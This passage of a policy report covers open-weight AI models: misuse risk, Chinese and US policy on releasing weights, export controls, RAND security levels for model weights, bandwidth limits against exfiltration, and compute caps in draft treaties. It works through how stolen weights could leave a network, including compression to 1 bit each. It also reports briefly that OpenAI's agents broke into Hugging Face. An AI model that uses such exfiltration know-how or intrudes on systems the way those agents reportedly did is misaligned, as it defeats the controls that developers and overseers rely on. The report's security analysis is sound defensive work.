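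There is nothing like a software update for a pathogen. Vaccines take months at best to develop and longer to reach people, so a lead of half a year gives defenders in biology much less. A contagious pathogen can also spread far beyond the place where someone released it, so a single success may be enough for a catastrophe. In that situation the average effect of a model on its users matters less than its effect on the chance that anyone at all succeeds. If 100 people try independently and each has a 0.1 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

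1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 9.5 percent

If a model raises each person's chance to 0.2 percent, the probability is about 18 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But a trial with 153 people could not detect a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, so even a null result from a much larger trial than February's would only partly ease this worry.

The main counterargument is that a biological attack requires physical work. The attacker needs materials, equipment and practice, each failure sets them back days or weeks, and mistakes can kill them. In cyber offence, the model can do most of the work itself and try again within minutes. The evidence that open models give real help is therefore much stronger in cyber offence, but the worst potential outcomes are in biology, where the evidence is weakest. Policymakers who wait for proof of harm will tend to act on cyber risks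 and miss biological ones.

### How a first major attack might come about

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that such an event has already happened and reason backward to its likely causes. The paper, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

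Casper explained the reasoning in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The team counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, a threshold taken from laws on frontier AI. The Red Fort bombing, with at least a dozen dead and more than 20 injured, appears to fall below it. Casper expects the first major event to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He says a company that uses every available protection on a closed model can make it very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly. But some companies don't use every protection, and open-weight models are hard to safeguard.

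This prediction is plausible but fairly hard to prove wrong. It would fail only if the attacker got the decisive help from a well-guarded closed model, and after a successful attack many people would conclude that the model had not been well guarded. Whether an attacker would use an open model or a poorly guarded closed one is a more informative question. The known plotters have mostly used commercial chatbots, which points to closed models so far, but that could change as companies tighten their safeguards and the people they turn away look for alternatives.

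It might also be hard to find out which it was, because the only trace of an open model might be on the attackers' own computer.

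## Governments that back the release of open weights

China and the United States both officially promote open weights, and several smaller states fund models that anyone may download. In October 2026 China also proposed export rules that would give it the legal power to refuse a release. Government support for release is a problem for any agreement to cap computing facilities, because a state could comply and still spread dangerous capability by letting its companies publish existing weights.

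### China's encouragement of open models

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidance on its AI Plus initiative, which aims to bring AI into industry, science and public services. The council told officials to support open-source AI communities and reward contributors, and encouraged universities to count such work towards students' credits. A month earlier, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China had published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, in which it offered other countries cooperation on open source but limited the free exchange of technology to non-sensitive resources. The Communist Party has proposed applying AI Plus across the whole economy in the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

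Most of the public money goes to computing. In July 2025 Shanghai announced subsidies worth 1 billion yuan (about 140 million dollars), including 600 million yuan for computing vouchers, which cover part of what a company pays to rent chips. Other Chinese cities issue similar ones. These vouchers support AI companies in general, so they make open models cheaper to build but do not specifically reward publishing weights.

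President Xi Jinping personally backed open models in July 2026, when he told the same conference that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Xi's next point was about risk awareness and control, so Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who concluded that China would support open weights whatever the risks. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and risk control. Since the government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not consider those models an unacceptable risk.

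Webster also asked what might change their minds. He thought dissidents with open models were unlikely to worry the government much, because reaching a large audience in China requires passing identity checks on closely watched platforms. He thought cyber threats to Chinese interests were a more plausible trigger. Two months later the Commerce Ministry proposed new controls and cited the danger of cyber attacks.

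### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights if the model meets any one of three tests:

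- Training it took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model seems to meet the first test, since the largest training runs took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models meet the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. ChinaTalk considers the second test the better measure of leading Chinese models, because most of them are mixtures of experts and take relatively little computation to train for their size. More models will probably meet it soon, since Alibaba said in September that it planned models with between 5 and 10 trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The third test is vague, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree.

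The size test would mostly affect models that outsiders find hard to adapt. At 4 bits per weight, a 2-trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, so anyone adapting it would need at least 13 H100s to hold it in memory. A smaller model that fits on one server could still be dangerous, but it would need a licence only if it met one of the other tests.

China's draft AI export controls would not stop most releases. The Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases and said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state-run Global Times. Selling access to a model through an API would not count as an export either. The ministry's full answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), describe the licensing as close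 to "approved on filing".

Some exports would be banned outright, including AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose open model that is good at hacking.

The consultation closed on 15 November, but the rules were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. However, a requirement that exporters of the listed technologies first register with the ministry took effect immediately. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) says this includes licensing model weights for use abroad. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), from the law firm Akin, says it remains unsettled which activities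 companies must register. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state-media account's report on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, so registration has not obviously slowed companies down.

Officials gave misuse as their main reason for the controls, including the danger that terrorists or other non-state groups might acquire the technology. ChinaTalk reads the controls on large models mainly as protection for China's intellectual property, and the ministry's answers give this some support. The ministry promised to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. That makes more sense for protecting a commercial lead than for safety, because a model remains just as useful to an attacker when a better one appears elsewhere, unless defenders have used the time to prepare.

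Companies have become more cautious since the announcement. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights. The draft rules may not be the only cause, since Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3 for safety work in August. The reductions would protect more if the companies left out the training that builds cyber skill than if they trained the models to refuse, because users can remove refusals much more easily than they can add skill.

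### The United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-source and open-weight AI. The White House argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, which would give them strategic value. It also argued that the country needed leading open models "founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to release their models. The practical measures were modest, and mainly aimed to give start-ups and academics easier access to computing and to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

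In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that makes the Olmo models, to build open models for science. The government's share was $75 million. At $2 per H100-hour, that share would pay for the main pretraining run of Olmo 3 nearly 40 times, although the money also has to cover staff and other work over several years.

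American officials have also chosen not to restrict release. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced licences for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted any model whose developer had published the weights, because it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

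The US government's support for open weights does not extend to Chinese models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Global Times, 2026). The order does not bind private companies, and Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers.

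Industry opinion is divided along commercial lines. Signatories of the July 2026 letter defending open weights included Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sells chips to people who run such models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. According to CBS News, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days later that he doubted open weights would make safeguards easier to develop and that they were at least as likely to make it harder.

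### Europe and the Gulf

The European Union's AI Act requires less documentation from developers of general-purpose models who publish the weights under a free and open licence. A developer loses this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest Llama 3 model exceeded that threshold and would not qualify. The EU also helps fund OpenEuroLLM, a project with a budget of about 37 million euros to build open models for European languages.

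In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion weights, trained on a public supercomputer. France announced 40 million euros for open generative-AI projects in 2023, and its public investment bank owns part of Mistral AI. These sums are small compared with what the leading companies spend.

The government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, whose Falcon models were among the strongest open-weight models of 2023. Pretraining them took thousands of chips. Two years later, another state-funded institution in Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released a reasoning model called K2 Think. The university used less compute by adapting an Alibaba Qwen model with 32 billion weights instead of pretraining its own.

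### Which releases the state pays for

A government can pay for a model, encourage a company to publish one, or not object when a company publishes one for its own reasons. The table shows who funds some well-known open models.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Role of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon) | Government of Abu Dhabi | Pays for the models |
| Swiss universities (Apertus) | Public budgets | Pays for the models |
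| Allen Institute for AI (Olmo) | Philanthropy, with a large federal grant | Pays part of the cost |
| Z.ai (GLM) | Private investors, city government funds, a stock-market listing | Part-owner, and encourages release |
| Mistral AI | Private investors, notably ASML | Minor shareholder and customer |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, which paid for its early models | Encourages release |
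| Moonshot (Kimi) | Venture investors, including Alibaba | Encourages release |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Its own shopping and cloud businesses | Encourages release |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Its own phone, appliance and car businesses | Encourages release |

The strongest open models mostly come from companies that publish them for commercial reasons, and the fully state-funded models have been weaker. If the Chinese government stopped promoting open source, Moonshot and Xiaomi would probably keep publishing their models as long as it helped their business.

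The division is less clear in China than in Europe, because Beijing can prevent a release without passing a law. A Chinese company that publishes a leading model can assume that officials have at least decided not to stop it. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that, with the October draft, Beijing is not cutting off the flow of open models but is making clear that it can.

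### The reasons for releasing weights

Most explanations of why governments and companies favour open weights start with the idea that people who build on a country's models may go on to buy its other services and adopt its technical standards. There is good evidence that the models spread. Stanford researchers found that 63 percent of the new fine-tuned models uploaded to Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. There is much less evidence that users stay loyal. A developer who has adapted one open model can adapt another for a few thousand dollars or less, and the owner earns nothing when people run the weights on their own machines. Webster sums up the return to Chinese companies so far as goodwill, exposure and perhaps a path to revenue.

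Chinese companies may also release weights because they are short of chips. A company that publishes its model does not have to run it for everyone, so it can keep more of its chips for training the next one. American export controls make this more attractive. A US Commerce Department rule issued in November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule counts digitally linked data centres together.

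A Chinese developer that publishes its weights can let foreign companies run the model on chips that the developer would struggle to rent itself. Amazon's cloud service offers Z.ai's models, according to The Straits Times. But a shortage of chips can't fully explain why developers publish weights. Meta published Llama when it had tens of thousands of H100s, and Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, has been among the most prolific publishers of open weights.

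Open models can also push down the prices that rivals charge, which China's government might welcome while the United States limits its access to chips. According to Global Times, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $20 for its flagship, Claude Opus 5.5. These prices don't show that anyone in government planned the gap. Anthropic could still charge about five times as much, so open models have not yet eliminated the premium for the best closed ones.

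Open weights appeal to countries without a leading AI company because they offer independence from foreign suppliers. A government that holds a copy of the weights can keep using them even if its relations with the supplier break down. France and Switzerland both make this argument. But the government still depends on someone else for the next model. The October draft made this dependence obvious to foreign users of Chinese models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that the draft could leave Indian businesses unsure about future releases, but nothing in it would take away the models they have already downloaded.

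### Chinese military researchers and Llama

Anyone can use a published model, including military rivals of the publisher's country. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted a 13-billion-weight Llama model for military use. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called it ChatBIT. Its intended uses included intelligence analysis, and later perhaps planning, simulated training and command decisions.

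The training would have cost very little. If each record averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through all of them would take about

6 × 13 billion × 100 million ≈ 8 × 10^18 FLOP

An H100 running at 30 percent of peak speed would do this in about seven hours for about 15 dollars. No facility cap could prevent a job that small, and neither could Meta. Its licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it against the Chinese army's researchers.

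It is harder to say what the researchers gained. They reported that ChatBIT did better than some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this. There was no sign that the army had put it into service. Meta called the use unauthorised and dismissed the Llama model as a single, outdated version. A 13-billion-weight Llama was far from the frontier by then, and stronger Chinese open models have since appeared, so Chinese researchers no longer need an American one. The case does little to show that Llama made the Chinese army more capable, though it is good evidence that weights cross borders regardless of their licence.

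Within days of the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Its licence had previously banned all military use, so rivals who ignored the licence could briefly use the published weights for military purposes while allies who complied could not.

### Release as a way round an agreement

Suppose two rival states agree to cap the number of chips at any one site, and inspectors confirm that both comply. A company in one of them has a strong closed model, trained before the agreement, and publishes its weights. Publishing them uses no training computation, so the state has not broken the cap. At 4 bits per weight, even a model with 2 trillion weights fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. People in any country can then fine-tune it on a few chips, far fewer than the limit under any cap that allows ordinary data centres.

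Weights that companies publish before the agreement have the same effect. Each release raises the capability available to everyone, and the cap can only slow progress from that level. A treaty would probably take years to negotiate. Open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so each year of talks would make roughly another year of frontier progress publicly available.

Negotiations could also speed up releases. China's draft controls would exempt technology that is already public, and ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. A treaty that restricted future releases but accepted past ones would create the same incentive. The evidence that companies respond this way is mixed so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed releases within a week of the announcement, but they may well have planned them beforehand,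 and Alibaba held back the weights of its flagship.

The side that is behind has more to gain from such a rush. By publishing a strong model, it reduces the value of its rival's closed models and gives up less of a lead than its rival would. This fits the recent pattern, in which Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open models while the leading American companies have kept their best models closed.

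Governments have reasons to hold back, because a state that releases a capable model also gives it to its enemies and its own criminals. Hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike research reported by Ding and Anderson, and the Chinese government gave attacks by non-state groups as a reason for its draft. A cap that slowed new training might also weaken the commercial incentive to release models. A company can give away this year's model when it expects to sell a better one next year. Under a cap, its existing models would keep their value for longer, so it would have less reason to publish them. A rush to release weights therefore seems more likely during negotiations than after an agreement is signed.

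Countries outside the agreement could download the best model that any party had published and, with no cap of their own, improve it with far more computation than the parties allow themselves. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think from a Chinese model on a small scale, and a country with large data centres could go much further. A party might also help a friendly non-party. IT之家 reports that China's Commerce Ministry has promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched. Nothing suggests that China intends to evade a treaty this way, but it could.

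### Release in the US–China talks

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Before they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Afterwards, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

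Neither government's announced topics include limits on the release of weights. The closest is testing before release, which would matter more for open models because nobody can recall them. But exchanging best practices would not oblige anyone to test a model or to hold back one that did badly.

Any binding AI deal between the United States and China looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Limits on open weights would be especially awkward to negotiate, because both governments promote open models and each wants the world to build on its own country's models.

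The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including any that companies published before its signature.

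## Theft of weights that were never released

Companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines. Someone who stole them could do whatever people already do with published weights, but would start from a better model. As of December 2026, no developer or government seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights.

### What a thief gains

A thief who holds the weights faces no logs or filters, and can remove the refusals as easily as anyone can with a published model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, gives this as its main reason for concentrating on weights. It cites training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only chips to run the model, which for a terabyte of weights means two servers of H100s, and knowledge of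 its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

The stolen model would be ahead of published ones by roughly the current gap, which AISI put at four to seven months in cyber offence. The gap would be wider if the company had not yet offered the model to customers.

Theft differs from release mainly in who ends up with the model. When a company publishes weights, attackers and defenders get them on the same day, and researchers can study how people might modify them. After a theft, only the developer and the thief have them. A thief who wants an advantage has good reason to keep the theft secret, because publishing the weights would give others the same advantage and boasting would alert the developer, who may not know that the theft happened.

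Theft by a state that keeps the weights secret is less dangerous in some ways than release, because the state would probably use the model for espionage or to improve its own AI and would not want terrorists to have it. But the thief may guard the copy worse than the developer did, and a criminal gang might sell copies to anyone who pays. If someone posted the weights online, anyone could download and fine-tune them, as happened with LLaMA in 2023.

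An agreement to cap computing facilities would probably make theft more attractive. A state that could no longer train a better model at home could still steal one, and the stolen model would stay near the frontier for longer if progress slowed.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and proposed five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

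| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Who might carry them out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| 3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
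| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Many intelligence agencies and the leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the best institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

Level 2 does not cover theft by insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The requirements then rise steeply, from two independent layers of defence at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5, so that the weights stay safe if some layers fail. At level 5, a company would also store the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies it needs to serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

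The levels are a more reliable guide to what a company is trying to achieve than to how to achieve it. The experts largely agreed on the measures for levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company could therefore adopt everything on RAND's list for level 4 and still lose its weights to an intelligence agency. RAND presents the lists as a starting point, not a complete standard.

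A thief who would settle for any strong model can target the least protected developer. One company's level 4 security does little to prevent this if its closest rival is at level 2.

### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that tie stricter security to more dangerous models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied protections meant to stop most thieves other than well-resourced states and sophisticated insiders. That sounds close to RAND's level 3, though Anthropic uses its own scale. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework recommend RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI bases its security requirements on its own capability levels.

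These are mostly commitments about how much security a model of a given ability should have. None of the three companies seems to have said publicly in 2026 which of RAND's levels it has reached.

Outside assessments are scarce too. An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most leading developers at level 2 or 3 and estimates that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and heavy investment. The post is one outsider's judgement, not an audit, so it is weak evidence about any particular company. But it fits the companies' own statements, since none has claimed it could stop a determined state.

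Companies have a fair reason to say little about their defences, because the details would help attackers. RAND accepts this, but argues that policymakers need to understand what a company's measures achieve when a failure would hurt people outside the company. An auditor could inspect a company in private and publish only its security level, which would reveal much less to an attacker than a description of the measures.

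### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Model weights are unusual among valuable secrets because they are so large. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, and noted that their size makes copying easier to spot or prevent. A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so the time it takes to leave a network is

seconds = 8 × 10^12 ÷ speed in bits per second

The middle column of the table gives the result for a one-terabyte file. The last column assumes that the file holds 500 billion weights at 16 bits each and that the thief shrinks them to 1 bit each before sending them.

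| Outbound speed | One terabyte | Same weights at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days |

A fast home connection provides a gigabit per second, and data centres have much faster links. Without a limit, an attacker could copy out the whole file before anyone looked at an alert.

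Developers limit outbound traffic to make weights harder to steal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Unlike most defences, this one doesn't depend on anticipating what an attacker will do. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). RAND asks for limits built into hardware from security level 4 upward. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), guidance for reaching RAND's highest level, also asks for them, because a hardware cap still works when attackers have evaded every other safeguard undetected.

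RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and put almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Both sides have a point, because customers' answers leave through the same connection as stolen weights would. If a company's models write a million tokens a second across all customers, at about 4 bytes per token, they send 32 megabits per second, or a terabyte about every three days. A company that size can't simply set its limit at 1 megabit per second. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text, which shrinks much more than weights do, so that the limit can be lowered without affecting users. It also proposes having a weaker model write the replies, with the most capable model only answering short questions from the weaker one. Neither measure helps much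 with a model that produces video, whose output can be far larger than text. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that organisations need other controls if a model is not much larger than the outputs it has to send.

Shrinking the weights is the most serious technical objection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could probably compress the weights to about 1 bit each. That work assumed the thief could repair the damage with further training, which takes chips and skill. A thief without them would have to take a larger file.

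A developer only needs to protect a model until open models overtake it. For copying a one-terabyte model to take at least a year, even if nobody notices and the thief shrinks the weights to 1 bit each, the limit would have to be about 16 kilobits per second. That is roughly 500 tokens of uncompressed text per second, enough to serve about ten customers at a time. A commercial service with a model that size therefore can't rely on the limit alone. It also has to detect the theft while it is under way, and the limit gives it days or weeks to do so instead of minutes. The limit works much better for models that only a few employees use and for models of many terabytes.

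A traffic limit also doesn't stop weights from leaving by another route. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a company may keep a second copy somewhere less well protected. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems and having staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult.

### Known cases of lost weights

RAND knew of one clear case of a leading model leaking permanently, LLaMA, and possibly a second, a Mistral AI model that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that leak. Both developers had already shared the weights with people outside their companies, so neither case shows that an attacker can break into a well-guarded data centre and steal a model.

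The nearest thing to a confirmed theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a California company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a known, financially motivated criminal group carried out the breach that Fireworks discovered on 6 October. Later that month, intruders reached the company's development machines through another firm that hosted them. Fireworks at first said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. It later said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The business site Inc. Russia reports that the company's notice of 9 November listed model weights among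 the compromised data.

Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, so the weights were probably customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. The theft would matter to the customers but would give the thieves little new capability.

The criminals seem to have wanted access to models rather than their weights. Fireworks described the breaches as part of a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges above 100,000 dollars in a single day. A hijacked account is more convenient than stolen weights for someone who only wants to use a strong model or sell access to it, because the account comes with the chips to run the model. But the access ends as soon as the owner closes the account.

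OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and could have compromised the weights of many models, since the site stores so many. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, and found no evidence of tampering with public models. The attack still suggests a weakness in RAND's scheme, which ranks attackers by their resources, because capable AI agents may let a small group attempt attacks that used to require a large one.

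The lack of a confirmed theft from a frontier developer is only modest evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never been made public. The intruders in such operations usually go undetected for years. Leaks by enthusiasts are much easier to count because the weights appear online.

### Trade secrets and copying through outputs

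News reports often describe the loss of things other than model weights as AI theft. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors in California charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. The allegation concerns what executives said, not model weights.

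Algorithmic secrets help someone who trains models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) gives them a separate set of five security levels because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a short conversation can reveal some of them. Limiting outbound traffic does little to protect them. A facility cap would hinder a thief who has only the secrets, because the thief would still have to train a model, but stealing the weights avoids that training.

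Distillation, or copying a model through its outputs, is the method behind Alpaca on a larger scale. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US law enforcement and intelligence officials accused Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy American developers' intellectual property. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China rejects such claims and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. The same article says that foreign developers also buy records of other people's conversations with American models, which the American companies find hard to stop.

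Distillation doesn't give the copier the original weights. The copier needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it, and usually ends up with part of the original's ability. But the copier has far less data to extract. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes, or 0.4 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model, and they leave the data centre as ordinary replies to paying customers.

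## Facility caps and post-training limits in proposed agreements

Someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights still needs chips to fine-tune the model. Several proposed agreements would limit how many chips people may use without supervision, or how much training they may do. Most of these limits are far above what an outsider would need to adapt an open model. The main exception is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes a separate limit on post-training.

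### Four drafts with numbers

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals on AI agreements and their verification, and found specific thresholds in only four. These are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, which proposes a "Compute Pause Button". The table gives totals in FLOP and speeds in FLOP per second, with the rough number of H100s in brackets.

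| Rule | MIRI | Miotti | Aguirre | Al Ramiah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Training monitored or licensed above | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^25 | None |
| Speed banned above | None | 10^19 (10,000) | 10^20 (100,000) | None |
| Speed monitored or licensed above | 1.6 × 10^16 (16) | 10^17 (100) | 10^18 (1,000) | None |
| Post-training | Banned above 10^23 | Licence for changes that increase capability | None | None |

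The 10^25 in the last column is doubtful. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as a threshold that regulatory proposals often cite, above which a run would face closer scrutiny, not a ban. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so his reading of the earlier one deserves some weight.

If the speed limits apply to sites, the largest site that needs no licence under Miotti's draft would take about three years at full speed to reach the total training compute that requires one. Under Aguirre's draft, it would take just under four months. Either site could train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek V3, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, without a licence. That would take almost a year at Miotti's limit and 35 days at Aguirre's, or a few times longer at realistic speeds. Both drafts are mainly meant to stop AI far more capable than V3, so they probably allow training at this scale on purpose.

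Miotti's post-training rule is the only one of the four that could cover a very small run, because it depends on how the model changes, not how much computation the change takes. This also makes it the hardest to enforce. Outsiders cannot tell that a four-hour job on one chip has made a model better at chemistry, so the rule relies on people applying for the licence. It is also unclear whether removing refusals would count, since that changes a model's behaviour greatly but its knowledge very little.

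### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone do a training run of up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. For a larger run, the country would have to send the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

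The facility cap would apply to any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Two eight-chip H100 servers in a building would be allowed, but adding a third would make all three a "covered chip cluster". Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, register them and gather them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips there and continue running existing models.

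The cap and the FLOP limits are connected by a short calculation. At full speed, sixteen H100s perform

16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

and reaching 10^22 FLOP takes

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

Each of the other limits is ten times the one before, so the times also rise tenfold. The last column assumes 30 percent of peak speed, as the earlier cost estimates did.

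| Limit | What happens above it | 16 H100s at full speed | 16 H100s at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
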